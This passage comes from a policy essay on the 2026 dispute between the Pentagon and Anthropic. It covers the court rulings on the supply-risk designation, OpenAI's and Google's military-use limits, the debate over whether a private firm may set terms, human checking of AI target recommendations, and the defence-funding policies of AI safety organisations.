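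The California ruling is more convincing on the facts about Claude, because it deals directly with how the department receives and tests the model. Once Anthropic has delivered a model, the company can't change it, shut it down or see the department's prompts. To update it, Anthropic has to train a new model, which the department and its cloud suppliers test before anybody uses it. The appeals court answered that Anthropic's control over training was enough, because a company can train limits into a model before handing it over, but this is true of every AI developer.

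### The model and its supplier

By the time of the California ruling, the department had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The government's lawyers argued that Anthropic was different because the department could no longer trust the company. In Tate's terms, this was a claim about lost trust in Claude's makers, not about whether Claude was less trustworthy than its competitors.

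Some of the appeal judges were more concerned about the technology. At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas said that the model "might not work in ways the government wants", and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The two judges later formed the majority. But a general worry about black boxes can't explain why the department excluded one supplier and moved the work to others whose models have the same weakness.

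The military's behaviour supports this reading. It kept using Anthropic's models in the war with Iran after the talks collapsed, according to a CNBC report cited by Freedom Bunker. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, a Romanian article relaying Al Jazeera, adds that the United States reportedly used the technology in the January operation that captured Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. Unpredictability didn't keep Claude out of these operations, and the department removed it only after a dispute about who sets the terms of its use. That counts against the critics' first premise, at least for language models that support human decisions.

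The appeals court's ruling could also discourage suppliers from being honest about a model's limits. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* suggests that the government can now use the 2018 law against American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with what it wants to do. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that seventeen former officials warned that no company can keep a promise to develop AI safely "if any safeguard DOD dislikes" can lead to a designation. For example, a supplier that finds its recogniser unreliable in dust may be less willing to forbid its use there. The supplier could still disclose the problem and let the department decide, so the ruling threatens contractual limits more directly than it threatens test reports.

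### The dispute in December 2026

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the decision exposes American firms to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Varona (2026) in *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The government replied on 18 November that the case raises no legal question important enough for a rehearing, according to Foretek (2026) in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. No decision on the request had been reported by early December.

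Courts seldom grant requests for a rehearing, but this one has a better chance than most. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), cites the dissent, the conflict with the California ruling and the importance of the issue as reasons. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, also expects a rehearing, because the full court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

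Until then, the designation under the 2018 law stands, and the department can order contractors to remove Anthropic's products from their work for it. The California injunction still blocks the broader measures. In practice, the department has largely stopped using Anthropic's products. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported in September that the department was close to shifting its classified AI work to other suppliers. On 20 November, Michael said the Pentagon no longer used Claude for "war activities".

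The evidence for the critics' fourth premise is mixed. The department replaced a major supplier in about seven months, and the military kept using Claude for at least part of that time, so the refusal probably delayed very little. The refusal was expensive for Anthropic, which claims to have lost billions of dollars in business, though the company still had a record stock-market listing in November. The department may have lost something too. The former officials cited its continued interest in Mythos, an Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding security flaws, as an example of what it could lose by excluding the company.

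### OpenAI's limits and Google's old pledge

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. In an internal memo that later leaked, Amodei called the deal's safety measures "safety theater". He was writing about a competitor on the day Anthropic lost the Pentagon as a customer, so his claim needs independent support.

OpenAI has since published its limits. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes a statement of principles from 8 July, in which OpenAI says its contracts rule out using its technology for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons systems, or "high-stakes automated decisions". As written, these limits are at least as strict as those Anthropic asked for. OpenAI also supports legislation on the riskiest military uses of AI.

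It isn't obvious why the department would accept these limits from OpenAI after calling Anthropic's intolerable. OpenAI's contract may mostly repeat what the law and the department's own policy already forbid, which would be compatible with "any lawful use". If so, the limits could weaken whenever the policy does, and the department is already due to rewrite its directive on autonomous weapons. Or the department's quarrel with Anthropic may have become personal by then. The contract's exact wording would help to decide between these explanations. The word "direct" is also ambiguous, since a model that writes a drone's software or suggests its targets may not be directing it.

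After its employees campaigned against Project Maven in 2018, Google published a list of AI applications it would not pursue, including weapons and some forms of surveillance. It removed the list in February 2025. In its revised principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for international law and human rights, but doesn't rule out any particular use. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior executive, argued at the time that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should work with governments to support national security.

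Google's pledge had lasted almost seven years, and the company could end it on its own. It is harder for a company to quietly drop a limit written into a contract, because the customer has also agreed to it, but Anthropic's experience shows that the customer can end the contract. Legislation would be more durable than a pledge or a contract, and it would bind every supplier as well as the Pentagon.

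### Can a private company set such terms?

Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, thought Anthropic was wrong to resist. Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that advises people on careers in areas such as AI safety, summarised and answered him a month after the break. In the account of Wiblin (2026), in *Are Anthropic and its supporters hypocritical, naive, and anti-democratic?*, Thompson's argument goes roughly as follows:

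1. Amodei compares powerful AI to nuclear weapons.
2. If he is right, a company that builds it is acquiring power that could rival the American military's.
3. No government will tolerate such a rival.
4. Anthropic therefore has to accept a subordinate position, or the government will try to destroy it.

Wiblin answers that this may predict how powerful governments behave, but doesn't show that anyone should accept it. He also doubts that fear of a rival explains what the department did, because a government with that fear would presumably deal with the whole industry, not single out the company that had done most to warn it of the danger. OpenAI and xAI were offering the government looser contract terms, but that would hardly make them less of a threat if the government feared a private company with military power.

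Both replies are strong, though the second is about this government's motives and doesn't answer Thompson's general argument. Wiblin thought Anthropic had a good chance in court and might soon win a preliminary injunction. Judge Lin (2026) granted one in the California case the day after Wiblin recorded the episode, but he didn't foresee Anthropic's loss in Washington. As for Thompson's prediction, the government has damaged Anthropic's business but is far from destroying the company.

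Palmer Luckey, the founder of the weapons company Anduril, made the objection on democratic grounds. He argued that even a simple rule against targeting innocent civilians requires someone to decide who counts as a civilian and what counts as targeting, and that Anthropic's terms would give an unelected company a say in those decisions. Wiblin accepts that this could be a reasonable basis for ending the contract. But he argues that elected leaders' democratic right to make military decisions doesn't entitle them to make any private company supply whatever they want on the government's terms.

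Luckey's objection applies much more to Amodei's argument about oversight than to his argument about reliability. A developer that reports how often its model picks the wrong target isn't making defence policy, any more than a manufacturer that says its aircraft will break up above a certain speed. Anthropic knows more about Claude's weaknesses than the department does. Amodei made this argument in a January email to the department, saying that his proposals came from understanding how the models fail and did not question the department's expertise in running operations. The oversight a weapon needs is a political question, on which Anthropic has no special expertise. The company can still decline to sell, but its view on oversight should carry less weight.

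### The objection from the other side

People who oppose military AI can criticise Anthropic for refusing too little. In his statement, Amodei takes pride in Claude's work for the armed forces, and American forces reportedly used one of the company's models to identify almost a thousand targets on the first day of the war with Iran. If the model isn't reliable enough to choose a target by itself, it will also make mistakes when it recommends one.

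Anthropic's position depends on how well a human checks those recommendations. If a model picked the wrong building in 10 cases out of 100 (an invented figure), a careful officer who caught eight of the mistakes would still allow two wrong strikes. An officer who had little time to check and caught only one would allow nine, almost as many as a fully autonomous weapon using the same model.

One team checking a thousand targets in 24 hours would have less than a minute and a half for each. Twenty teams would have nearly half an hour, which might be enough for a proper check. There appears to be no public information on how many people checked targets in Iran or what they rejected. Without it, it is impossible to say how much the distinction between recommending and deciding protected people near the targets.

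Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker's complaint that policymakers focus on hypothetical weapons could also be made about Anthropic. Its limit covers a weapon that the department says it doesn't want, but not the use of models as advisers, which has already begun. The reliability research it offered might have done more good here, because a model that made fewer mistakes as an autonomous weapon would probably make fewer as an adviser too.

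Amodei could reply that commanders would choose targets anyway, perhaps with worse information, and that a human who takes the job seriously is a real safeguard. Whether that defence succeeds depends on what the model replaced and how many strikes it added. Nobody has measured these for other military AI, and Anthropic would have had trouble measuring them for Claude because it couldn't see how the department used the model.

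### Safety organisations

Independent AI safety organisations have said much less about defence money than the companies have. Five of the best known are METR, which measures how well AI systems carry out long tasks, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, Redwood Research, FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety. None appears to have published a policy on whether it would accept defence ministry funding, or on what terms.

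The lack of a policy doesn't show whether they take such money or would refuse it. Contact with defence officials is also weak evidence that they take it. For example, FAR.AI hosted the talk on the Pentagon's preparedness for advanced AI, but that doesn't show that it took a defence grant.

A written policy would be particularly useful for organisations that evaluate models. An evaluator funded by the Pentagon would have a financial reason to soften its report if it found a serious fault in a model the Pentagon relied on. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic might make the evaluator more nervous about displeasing it. A policy that guaranteed publication, or capped the share of income from any one government, would reduce that pressure and let outsiders judge the results more fairly.

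The UK AI Security Institute is in a different position because it is part of the British government's science and technology ministry. In February 2025 the government changed "Safety" in the institute's name to "Security" and said the institute would work with Dstl, the defence laboratory that ran the British triage trials, to assess the risks of advanced AI. The institute is also a partner in the Laboratory for AI Security Research, which the government announced in late 2024 and which includes Dstl and the intelligence agency GCHQ.

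The stated purpose of these documented working relationships with defence is to understand threats to national security. They don't show that the defence ministry pays for the institute's alignment research or that the results have helped to field a weapon. The institute doesn't appear to have published a rule on how the armed forces may use its work. Researchers who apply to the Alignment Project because it looks like a civilian alternative to DARPA should therefore ask about the rights to their results, as they would with any other funder.
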